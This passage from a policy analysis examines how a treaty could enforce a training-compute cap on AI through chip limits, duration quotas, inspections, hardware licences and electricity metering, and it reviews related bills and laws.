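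The argument then depends on whether 10^24 FLOP is a sensible cap. MIRI defends it mainly on the grounds that nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would take, so it is safer to stop early. It also thinks that today's largest models may be close to dangerous abilities, and that methods would keep improving during the year or two a treaty would take to come into force. But it admits that even 10^24 FLOP is a gamble. Someone who thinks the present frontier is safe has no reason to accept so low a cap, and would find a limit of sixteen chips absurd.

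### From a planning horizon to a number of chips

The objector's method is sound even for people who reject the cap behind it. It starts with a length of time and works out the chips, where the draft starts with sixteen chips and reports the time. For a guarantee, the steps are:

1. Take the lowest cap that the chip limit has to enforce.
2. Fix the planning horizon, T.
3. Take the chip's peak speed in its fastest usable format, H, and assume 100% utilization.
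4. Calculate N = C / (H × T) and round down.

Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the horizon is ten years. An H100 at its FP8 peak performs 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP in ten years. The cap is 1.6 times that figure, so the authority could let people keep one H100 without monitoring. Even if it assumed the FP16 peak, it could allow only three.

The table gives the same calculation for other horizons and caps, before rounding down. All figures are H100s at their FP8 peak.

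| Planning horizon | Cap of 10^23 FLOP | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| 5 years | 0.3 | 3.2 | 32 | 320 |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |

A limit of sixteen H100s guarantees that a training run stays within 10^24 FLOP for one year, or within 10^25 FLOP for ten. A single H100 could exceed 10^23 FLOP, the draft's ceiling for further training of existing models, after about 19 months, so no practical chip limit can enforce that ceiling against an owner willing to train for longer.

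A rule-maker could base the assumed run length on past training runs. The longest published run lasted 296 days, which suggests assuming one year. But an evader under a treaty would have fewer chips and less reason to hurry than the developers of those runs, so it might train for longer.

The length of the halt is a safer starting point, and chip failures limit how long a horizon is needed. If 9% of the surviving chips failed each year and the owner couldn't replace them, a chip would work for about 10.6 years on average. Training until the last chip died would therefore yield no more computation than running the full cluster for 10.6 years, so a ten-year horizon guards against nearly every run without replacements, however long it lasts. The true failure rate is probably lower, though. At 5%, the average life would be about 19 years, and even a single H100 could eventually reach 10^24 FLOP.

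An authority could instead set a short horizon and lower the chip limit later if it grew worried. That would work on owners who obey the new limit, but an evader halfway through a secret run would keep the chips, and inspectors might have no record of who owned a cluster that had been legal until then.

### When the cap has to fall

All of these calculations hold the cap constant, but the cap has to fall as training methods improve, and the chip limit has to fall with it. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of x each year, then to keep the same horizon a limit that starts at N₀ must shrink after t years to:

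N = N₀ / x^t

Scher and colleagues used the older estimate of about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still cited an estimate that the computation needed to pre-train language models halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year.

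Estimates that include post-training are higher. A member of Epoch AI puts the rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI gives two averages for 2023 to 2025, 16-fold and 60-fold. Its best guess is 20-fold, with a range from twofold to 200-fold.

MIRI's calculation has weaknesses. It fits a separate trend for each level of ability, and the trends range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on the analysis, a critic argued that a few inefficient early models had inflated the result. After MIRI removed the two models the critic named, the two averages were 16-fold and 44-fold. The critic also suspected that newer models do well partly because developers train them to pass the tests, but still expected the computation needed to match one efficient model to fall nearly 13-fold in the following year.

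The higher estimates probably suit a chip limit better. They measure how little computation a developer needs to match an ability that someone else has already reached, which is what an evader would be trying to do under a treaty. The evader could also use existing models, which the draft lets people keep running, to write training text for a new one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of its training computation. A research ban would slow progress, but it would not take away methods people already know.

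The table applies three rates to the draft's limit. The last column shows the case where the authority lowers the cap but leaves the limit at sixteen H100s, which run at the speed the drafters assume.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Chip limit after one year, same horizon | Time until the limit is below one H100 | Time to the lowered cap after one year, on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 2.5 years | 8 months |
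| 10-fold | 1.6 | 1.2 years | 2.4 months |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | 11 months | 5 weeks |

Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed 7.2-fold. To offset an invention of that size, a limit of sixteen chips would have to fall to about two, possibly with little warning. The draft restricts research partly for this reason.

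Aguirre's proposal starts with a longer run length, since a cluster at his speed line would need 32 years to reach his cap. He would let an international agency lower the cap to make up for better algorithms. If the agency cut it threefold each year, the run length would fall to 14 months after three years. If it cut the cap tenfold each year, the run length would fall to less than two weeks over the same period. Keep the Future Human also notes that chips get cheaper by about 30% a year for the same performance, so a fixed speed line applies to smaller and smaller clusters.

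### Clusters that never come near the cap

A training cap affects only people who train very large models, but a chip limit affects everyone who owns enough chips. Under the draft, anyone may do a run of 10^21 FLOP without approval, and 64 H100s could finish one in about four and a half hours. The owner of those 64 chips would still have to keep them in a declared facility, even if they never did a larger run or never trained anything.

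The drafters' examples of clusters over the limit include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, and every supercomputer. A weather-forecasting supercomputer would need monitoring because its owner could use it for AI. The owner would also have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving chips. Large data centres could stay where they are under private ownership, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, since many companies already rent computing power that way. It would be harder on an organisation that keeps its computers on site to protect confidential data.

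Longer planning horizons increase these burdens. With a ten-year horizon and a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the limit would be one H100, so the rule would apply to a single ordinary eight-chip server, which costs about $250,000 at the drafters' price per chip. With Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, the same horizon would allow about 1,600 H100s, and the rule would affect only large companies and institutions.

A lower limit would also affect who can run the largest public models privately. Barnett estimates that the parameters of the biggest openly available models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold such a model with some left over for running it. Eight have 0.64 terabytes, so their owner would have to compress the model or keep part of it in slower memory. Barnett wants people to keep access to existing models, partly because losing it would make a halt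 less popular.

He would give up that freedom if someone released a catastrophically dangerous model. Training such a model might take 10,000 chips or more, but running it might take only a few, so governments would have to monitor every cluster that could run it. The limit would then depend on how many chips the model needs to run, not on the time to cap.

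## Adding a limit on duration

A limit of sixteen H100s guarantees that an owner stays below 10^24 FLOP for only one year, because the chips can keep running after that. A limit on duration would close that gap, since capping the number of chips, their speed and their running time also caps the total FLOP. If no run could last longer than 90 days, an owner could keep about 130 H100s running at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or about 65 at their FP8 peak, before a run could reach 10^24 FLOP.

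The difficulty is deciding what the 90 days apply to. They could be counted for a job (one continuous execution of a training program), a model together with the earlier models whose parameters it reuses, a chip, or a holder (the person or organisation that controls the chips). An evader could pause the run, move it to other chips, or start a "new" run from the parameters of the old one. The table shows how each tactic affects the count.

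| The clock runs for | Pause and resume | Move to other chips | Continue from existing parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job | Restarts | Restarts | Restarts |
| A model and its ancestors | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| A chip | Continues | Restarts on the new chips | Continues |
| A holder | Continues | Continues, unless someone else holds the new chips | Continues |

### Why a limit per job fails

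Ordinary training runs already consist of many jobs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes how its developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. Training restarted after faults, and a separate program that monitored the prediction error could also resume it from a checkpoint. A rule against jobs longer than 90 days would delay such a team by a few minutes every 90 days.

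The draft treaty is vulnerable to the same trick. Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which leaves open whether a process that stops and resumes is one run or two. The treaty requires reporting from 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s reach in about a week. If each job counted as a separate run, the owner of those sixteen chips could run a hundred jobs in sequence, each just below the threshold, and perform almost 10^24 FLOP in two years without having to report any of them.

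*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes monitoring training through the chips, suggests a way to expose such chains. Every run would have to start from random parameters that a known generator produces from a short seed. An inspector could rerun the generator and compare the results. Trained parameters can't come out of a random generator, so a developer could not pass off the middle of a long run as the start of a short one. Fine-tuning also starts from trained parameters, so the rule would need an exception for developers who declare the model they started from, and the authority would have to add the two models' FLOP totals.

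### Counting by model

Adding totals across models requires a rule for the compute used to make earlier models, such as the one the European Commission has for its systemic-risk threshold. If a developer starts from existing parameters or merges the parameters of several models, the compute that produced them counts toward the new model. So does the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. The Commission also leaves out failed experiments with synthetic data and the training of "parent" models in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's output.

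In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre goes further with what he calls a compute causal graph, the set of all computations that could have changed a model's output if their results had been different. It includes preparing the data and training the model. If part of the data came from another AI model, the graph also includes that model's training, and so on back to the point where a human significantly changed the material. Aguirre, like the Commission, excludes trial models that people looked at and threw away.

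Suppose a developer takes an existing model, trains it further on private text written by a larger model, and abandons several trial runs.

| Part of the work | FLOP | European Commission | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the original model | 6 × 10^23 | Counts | Counts |
| Training it further | 3 × 10^23 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating the private text | 2 × 10^23 | Counts | Counts |
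| Training the larger model | 5 × 10^24 | Excluded | Counts |
| Abandoned trial runs | 4 × 10^23 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Total | | 1.1 × 10^24 | 6.1 × 10^24 |

Counting only the further training would give 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of a 10^24 cap. Under both cumulative rules, the model exceeds the cap. Under Aguirre's, so would almost any model that learned from the private output of today's largest systems, however little training it received itself.

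Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that if the compute used to train a model's ancestors doesn't count, a developer can cut training compute by up to about tenfold by reusing a model, for example through distillation, and by 20% to 76% by enlarging a trained one. They recommend that American rules count fine-tuning when it uses more than 15% as much compute as the original training, because at 14.4% it raises a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%. A cut-off like this has to apply to all rounds of fine-tuning together. Otherwise a developer could add seven rounds of 14% each and nearly double the model's training compute without any of it counting.

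Erben and colleagues recommend counting every computation that directly changes the parameters of a deployed model unless a specific exclusion applies. They also warn that companies now update their models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

The more serious problem with a hidden cluster is the lack of evidence. A model's parameters contain no record of their training, so the owner of sixteen chips could spend a year training a model on them and then claim to have downloaded it. Ancestry rules define the offence, but an authority that wants to limit training time directly has to measure something about the chips.

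### A yearly quota of chip-hours

One measurable quantity is the chip-hour. To turn a training cap into a quota, an authority would:

1. Divide the cap by the chip's peak speed. At the H100's FP8 peak, 10^24 FLOP is about 140,000 chip-hours.
2. Divide the result by the planning horizon. For ten years, that leaves 14,000 chip-hours a year.
3. Register the holders and give each one that quota.
4. Require anyone who needs more to use a declared facility, where inspectors can see the work.

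Sixteen H100s running all year would use about 140,000 chip-hours, so under this quota they could run for a tenth of the year, or about 36 days. An owner of 64 could run them all for nine days. A chip limit with the same ten-year horizon would allow only one H100, because 1.6 has to be rounded down. One H100 running all year uses 8,760 chip-hours, so the quota permits a little more computing in total. It also lets the owner do the work in bursts. A university lab that trains small models a few weeks a year would much prefer the quota.

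The quota also makes most questions about ancestry unnecessary, because it counts an hour the same way whether the chip is starting a run, resuming one or fine-tuning somebody else's model. But it counts hours unrelated to training too. A company that kept eight H100s busy answering customers' questions would use 70,000 chip-hours a year, five times its allowance. Exempting that work would mean checking what the chips were doing, which the quota was supposed to avoid.

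Cloud companies already keep the necessary billing records, which show the type of chip, the hours and the network connections. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of twenty ways to monitor or control AI chips, and placed billing records among those that authorities could use now. Ansari also describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

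Each company's records cover only that company. They omit chips that people own and run themselves, and a customer can split the work among several providers or countries. A quota holder can also split into several companies. Ten companies with a quota of 14,000 chip-hours each have 140,000 between them, enough to reach the cap within a year if they pass one checkpoint around. To detect this, an authority would need to know who ultimately owns each company, as banks are supposed to know about their customers. Ansari considers identity checks feasible for a single provider but difficult to coordinate across many.

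### Inspections at fixed intervals

Inspectors could instead visit every cluster and stop any illegal run they find, so that no illegal run could last longer than the interval between visits. With a visit every 90 days, reaching 10^24 FLOP between visits would take about 130 chips running at 10^15 FLOP/s, compared with 16 chips over two years. The limit on cluster size could therefore be about eight times as high as under a chip limit alone.

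The draft treaty already requires governments to update their registers of large clusters at least every 90 days. Extending that schedule to small clusters would mean sending inspectors to thousands of offices and laboratories. The visits would achieve their purpose only if inspectors could recognize training and stop the owner from resuming it from saved progress.

The second condition is the harder one. A checkpoint of about 1.1 terabytes fits on a drive the size of a phone, and a copy may already be on a rented server in another country. An owner could delete the run in front of the inspectors and restore it the same evening. The larger clusters would then do harm, because 130 chips would add another 10^24 FLOP to it every 90 days, about eight times as fast as the 16 the draft allows.

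Recognizing training is easier, at least when nobody is hiding it. Ansari reports that software trained on data from a supercomputer identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but that researchers have not systematically tested such software against people who disguise their work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests disguises in simulation. During ordinary training the chips calculate and exchange results in step, so the building's power draw rises and falls with every iteration. The paper's method tracks that rhythm even when it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false alarm rate.

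They then tried eight ways of hiding training. Only one worked, which was varying the amount of work in each iteration by extreme amounts. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same prediction error, which would lengthen a 90-day run to between six and eleven months.

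These results support a permanent meter more than inspections every 90 days. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can pause the training run the night before and run a chatbot on the chips instead. Surprise inspections would help, and so would chips that keep a record between inspections.

Shavit's design provides such a record. At random times, on average about once every ten days, the chip's built-in software stores a digital fingerprint of whatever part of the model is in its memory. The owner keeps a full account of each training run, including the data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the fingerprints, and ask for the account that explains each one. They check the account by repeating short stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trust. Pausing the run before a visit or hiding a checkpoint doesn't erase the fingerprints.

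With these records, a longer run gives the evader almost no advantage. A two-year run on 16 chips uses half as many chips as a one-year run on 32, but inspectors have twice as long to pick one of them. By Shavit's formula, inspectors would have to check about 150 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a 10^24 FLOP run somewhere among 1,000 H100s within 30 days of the run's end. Among ten million H100s, they would have to check about 1.5 million a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the work would take up to 1,500 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material worldwide, had about 280 in 2021.

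Parts of this design don't exist yet. Shavit leaves open how to make the account of a training run hard to forge, and researchers have found ways to fool an earlier method for a related problem. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Chips also have no simple way to distinguish training from work such as climate modelling, so Shavit's design would have to exempt some chips from recording until somebody finds one.

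### Metered licences

Under a metered licence, the chip itself enforces the time limit. Aguirre's "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, would permit a certain amount of computing, after which the user would need new permission. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) gives a detailed design:

1. The regulator writes a small file that names one chip, gives a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace the chip's work) and carries a unique licence number.
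2. The regulator signs the file with a secret cryptographic key.
3. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence is meant for it, and confirms that nobody has used the licence before.
4. The chip counts its cycles and stops when it has used up the allowance, unless it finds another valid licence in its memory.

The chip could count other things instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists elapsed time, multiply-accumulate operations, data sent to memory and energy, and cites an argument that clock cycles are relatively easy to track and hard to tamper with. A chip can do only so many operations per cycle, so a limit on cycles also limits FLOP, whatever the chip's utilization. But a new chip that does more operations per cycle in a shorter number format would need a lower cycle limit.

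If licences lasted only a week, the owner of sixteen H100s would have to ask for permission to continue at about the point where the draft's duty to report begins. But the regulator would learn from the request only that the chips had been busy. It would still need a reason to refuse, such as a yearly quota or evidence of what the chips were doing. Licences can therefore enforce a time limit, but the limit has to be designed first. Time used under each licence must also count toward the holder's total, since an owner whose licences had run out on some chips could otherwise move the checkpoint to chips with unused licences.

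Researchers disagree about how soon this could work. Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, but Ansari puts both on-chip metering and hardware licences in the category "requires R&D", meaning that they look possible but have no working prototypes. H100s contain counters for operations, but NVIDIA built them for debugging, and they would be the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. A stronger design would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors, but the design would require manufacturing new chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, published in July 2026, still describes most enforcement mechanisms as policy proposals that engineers could not yet build.

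Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four years before enough new chips are in use. Scher and colleagues expect that developing mechanisms that could withstand secret cheating by a government would take two to five years. They think adding them to existing chips would then take another one or two years if authorities had already located the chips. Both forecasts draw on the same 2024 report, so their agreement is weak evidence. Even the shortest of these timelines, about three years, is longer than the two-year run that the licences are supposed to prevent.

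Attackers could also target the licences themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes licences as a "pause button" for AI development, identifies forgery as a key risk. Governments may also refuse to buy chips that a rival could switch off. Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from several governors, so that no single governor controls whether the chips run.

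### The duty to report and the cost of enforcing it

The draft treaty already sets a legal time limit, because its reporting duty means sixteen H100s may train for only about a week without permission. Before a longer run, a government must hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An owner who continued a run for two years without permission would be breaking the treaty for all but the first week.

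No inspector monitors a cluster of that size, however, so compliance depends on the law and the risk of discovery. The draft protects and rewards whistleblowers, allows governments to demand inspections of suspicious sites, and forbids moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring. These measures work better against long runs. If the chance of discovery were 2% a month, a three-month run would have a 94% chance of going undetected and a two-year run 62%. At 5% a month, the two-year run's chance would fall to 29%. Nobody knows the real monthly chance, which would depend on how many people knew about the cluster.

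Measuring the time directly would remove some of that uncertainty but lose much of the advantage of counting chips. An inspector can count chips in an afternoon, and under the draft an owner of sixteen or fewer has no paperwork. A quota would require that owner to register and log every hour, and inspections would bring outsiders into the server room four times a year. Under a licence, using the chips would require a foreign official's signature.

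The burden would also fall mostly on honest owners, who would register their clusters. Small clusters are the hardest to find, and an authority can't meter one it hasn't found, so an evader would keep quiet about chips bought before the treaty. Shavit would like to exempt some chips used for teaching and small research projects, because monitoring would cost their owners too much. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, that exemption couldn't cover clusters of sixteen or more chips.

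## Adding a limit on energy

Chips need electricity for every operation, so a limit on electricity would also limit training compute. Most buildings already have a meter, which adds up electricity use for as long as the chips run. But the amount of training a kilowatt-hour can power varies about ninefold between plausible cases and grows with each generation of chips.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts or kilowatts (kW). Energy is the total electricity it uses, measured in joules or kilowatt-hours (kWh). A machine drawing one watt for one second uses one joule, and a machine drawing one kilowatt for one hour uses 1 kWh, or 3.6 million joules. Power corresponds to FLOP/s, and energy to FLOP.

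A limit on power, like a limit on chips, doesn't restrict how long a cluster runs. Sixteen H100s draw about 24 kW, including their servers and cooling, and would reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about two years if each achieved 10^15 FLOP/s. A 24 kW limit would let them run for a third year and exceed the cap. A power limit would also weaken as chips improved, because newer chips do more operations per joule. If efficiency rose by a factor of 1.34 each year, a 24 kW cluster built five years later would reach the cap in less than six months. A chip limit in H100-equivalents would hold the cluster's speed roughly constant.

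An energy limit restricts total energy use, as the training cap restricts total compute. An owner allowed 420 megawatt-hours (MWh; 1 MWh is 1,000 kWh) could run sixteen H100s for two years or 130 for 90 days, and would get about the same training compute either way.

### How much electricity a run uses

The energy for a training run is:

energy = training compute / achieved FLOP per joule

The achieved FLOP per joule is a chip's achieved speed divided by the power it draws. An H100 that achieves 10^15 FLOP/s and draws 1.5 kW, or 1,500 joules per second, gives:

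10^15 / 1,500 ≈ 6.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule

A run of 10^24 FLOP then needs:

10^24 / (6.7 × 10^11) ≈ 1.5 × 10^12 joules ≈ 420 MWh

Multiplying power by time gives the same answer, since 24 kW for 17,500 hours (two years) is 420 MWh.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the average American household's electricity use at 10,800 kWh a year, or a continuous 1.23 kW. Sixteen H100s therefore draw as much power as about 20 homes.

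| Training compute | Energy | Years of one US household's use | Power over two years | Power over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 420 MWh | 39 | 24 kW | 190 kW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4,200 MWh | 390 | 240 kW | 1.9 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 42,000 MWh | 3,900 | 2.4 MW | 19 MW |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce AI treaties, lists ordinary buildings with similar loads. Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or telecoms equipment draw around 100 kW, about four times as much as the sixteen chips. Large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses draw about 1 MW. A two-year run of 10^25 FLOP draws more than the mid-size businesses but less than the large hospitals, and one of 10^26 FLOP draws more than twice as much as the hospitals.

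### Checking the figure of 1.5 kW

NVIDIA rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. Real servers draw less. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that a server at Brookhaven National Laboratory drew a median of 7.92 kW while training a language model with 13 billion parameters, and about 8.4 kW in a stress test that loaded every chip fully. A follow-up, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), adds a cloud company's measurements of 512 H100s, which averaged 7.67 kW per server while training a model the size of GPT-3. Servers in a large cluster therefore seem to draw about as much as a single server.

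These figures leave out the building's cooling. Engineers account for it with power usage effectiveness, which is a facility's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. Pilz and colleagues cite American averages for 2023 of 1.14 for specialised AI data centres and 1.43 for all data centres. At those ratios, the Brookhaven server's 0.99 kW per chip becomes 1.13 kW and 1.42 kW respectively. For peak demand, Pilz and colleagues multiply the chip's rated 700 watts by 2.03 to include the rest of the server and the network, then by a factor for cooling, to get about 1.6 kW. The figure of 1.5 kW is therefore high for an efficient data centre but reasonable for two servers in an ordinary building.

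The achieved speed matters more than the power. The next table combines these power figures with speeds from earlier sections.

| Speed per H100 | Power per H100 | Energy for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak (1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s) | 0.99 kW, server only | 140 MWh |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.13 kW | 310 MWh |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.5 kW | 420 MWh |
| DeepSeek-V3's achieved speed (3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s) | 1.5 kW | 1,260 MWh |

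A badly run server wastes electricity because it draws a lot of power even when its chips are waiting. Latif and colleagues trained an image-recognition model twice, showing it the same pictures 200 times in each run. With batches of 512 pictures, the chips were busy 36% of the time and the run used 123 kWh. With batches of 4,096, they were busy 77% of the time and the run used 30 kWh. The run with smaller batches drew about a quarter less power but took five times as long.

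To guarantee that no owner exceeded the cap, an authority would have to set the energy allowance at the top row's 140 MWh. An honest owner whose chips ran as slowly as DeepSeek's could then perform only about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a ninth of the cap.

### Allowances and better chips

A fixed energy allowance also permits more training every year. Pilz and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed per watt of leading AI supercomputers rose 1.34 times a year between 2019 and 2025, almost entirely because their owners bought more efficient chips. After five years at that rate, 420 MWh would be enough for about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 90% confidence interval, 1.25 to 1.43 times a year, gives a threefold to sixfold increase. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite a faster trend of about 1.6 times a year for chips, which would make the increase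 about tenfold. A 16-bit trend excludes further gains from shorter number formats.

To keep the allowance in line with a constant cap, an authority would have to cut the allowance by about a quarter each year. If it also lowered the cap threefold each year to offset better training methods, it would have to cut the allowance by about three quarters each year.

The efficiency trend matters less if a treaty keeps new chips out of unmonitored buildings, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would. H100s that an evader hid before the treaty don't become more efficient when others buy better chips. Software that runs them closer to their peak would still help the evader, but only up to the figure in the top row of the table.

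Where old and new chips are both in use, a single energy allowance permits more computation on the newer ones. Suppose the best chips are 4.3 times as efficient as an H100. To keep their owners below 10^24 FLOP, the authority would have to set the allowance at about 97 MWh. An owner of H100s could then perform only 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The authority could give each type of chip its own allowance, but it would then need to know who owned which chips. With that information, it could count chip-hours directly and wouldn't need the electricity figures.

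### What a meter can and cannot show

A meter records total electricity use even if the owner pauses a run, restarts it from a checkpoint or calls it a new model. Reading the meter doesn't require access to the owner's code, data or parameters, and the electricity company usually has the readings already. Scher and colleagues also expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence, because it is less sensitive.

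The readings are most useful for ruling out a violation. With ten megawatt-hours of electricity, H100s could perform at most about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, even at their FP8 peak and with no electricity used for cooling. If a site's owner has only H100s and the site has used that much since they arrived, the chips there can't have come near 10^24 FLOP. This conclusion holds only if the owner has no other source of electricity.

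High readings prove much less, because a server that answers customers' questions all day may use as much electricity as one that trains a model, and an idle server uses some too. The Brookhaven machine drew 1.86 kW when idle, so two like it would use about 65 MWh over two years without training anything. Scher and colleagues think that distinguishing training from running finished models probably requires inspectors to have physical access to the chips, at least at first.

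Newkirk and colleagues found that a server's power draw jumps between high and low levels while it trains a language model, but was steadier for the image models they measured. These patterns don't show up in a monthly energy total, so an inspector using the detection method of Kimpson and colleagues would have to attach a meter that takes readings more often to a known cluster.

A building's meter also counts everything else in the building. In a university department that draws 500 kW on average, sixteen H100s would add less than 5%, an increase that a hot summer could hide. The problem gets worse with a long planning horizon. Spreading 420 MWh over ten years leaves 42 MWh a year, about the use of four American homes, so a company could exceed the allowance without owning any AI chips. The limit would have to apply to a separate meter on the servers. Installing that meter and protecting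 it from tampering would remove much of the advantage of using meters that already exist.

### Finding clusters from electricity records

Electricity records could also help inspectors find undeclared clusters. In MIRI's assessment, Scher and colleagues rate electricity monitoring as very useful to international inspectors looking for sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. They rate it as only somewhat useful at that size to domestic authorities, who have better tools. They don't list it as useful to either group for sites of 1,000 or fewer.

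Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 MW. Few sites use that much power continuously, and some of those that do aren't running AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. They add 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of them much larger, as well as smelters, chip factories, paper mills and big hospital campuses. Inspectors could visit that many sites, and satellite images would shorten the list, because a 10 MW cluster needs a row of cooling towers even though it fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have cooling towers.

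The list grows quickly as the clusters shrink. A thousand H100s draw about 1 MW, and between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres use at least that much, besides the hospitals and hotels. A hundred H100s draw about 100 kW, as do millions of American businesses. Unlike most businesses, data centres use nearly as much power at night as by day, but refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges also run all night. Sixteen chips draw only about 24 kW, so a search for them would have to cover even more buildings.

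Sites that train quickly are visible because they draw a lot of power. At 1.5 kW per H100, a 10 MW site would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 42 hours. An evader who took two years would need about 1/400 as much power. Electricity records are therefore most useful against evaders who train quickly, whereas a chip limit is weakest against those who train slowly.

Wasil and colleagues (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024) proposed monitoring energy use to find unauthorized data centres or training runs, and noted that smaller violations might need more precise methods. Better meters wouldn't help against an owner who avoided the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it relatively easy to hide a cluster of any size by generating electricity privately. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred MW, while 100,000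 H100s need about 130 MW. Few organisations could build a reactor in secret, but generating 24 kW would be much easier to hide.

### Bills and laws on AI's electricity use

Recent bills and laws mostly cover the electricity used by data centres, not the total used for one model. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026), a review of eleven jurisdictions, found that environmental rules apply mainly to facilities and that few places outside the EU require companies to disclose AI's energy use.

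The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define, and any site with a peak load above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kW to a single server rack. A House version went to committee in June, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

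The 20 MW line is a power threshold, and the bill doesn't limit how long existing data centres may run or what they may train. A 20 MW supply would run about 13,000 H100s at 1.5 kW each, and they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 87 days. To keep a site below 10^26 FLOP for two years, the power limit would have to be about 2.4 MW.

The bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish each site's energy use every quarter. That figure is a total, so it would give an upper bound on the site's training compute. A 20 MW site running at full power would use about 44,000 MWh in a quarter, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. But the same figure could also come from a site that trained ten smaller models, or one that trained nothing and served customers.

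The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 in September, according to *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* (Hale, 2026). The bill would shift the cost of grid upgrades to data centres, which might make large sites more expensive but wouldn't cap how much they compute.

In Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), Kirsten Stade introduces a proposed Limits to AI Act, citing the risk of human extinction and the resources that data centres use. She describes their growth in gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW), from 0.1 GW for the largest site in 2010 to as much as 2 GW now. A 2 GW site filled with H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 21 hours, so it could still complete a training run of that size within weeks even if its power were cut drastically.

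The EU comes closest to measuring energy per model. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how much energy each model consumes, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. This requirement doesn't limit consumption. A provider that doesn't know the figure may base it on the computing resources it used, but then the figure can't be used as an independent check on the FLOP total.
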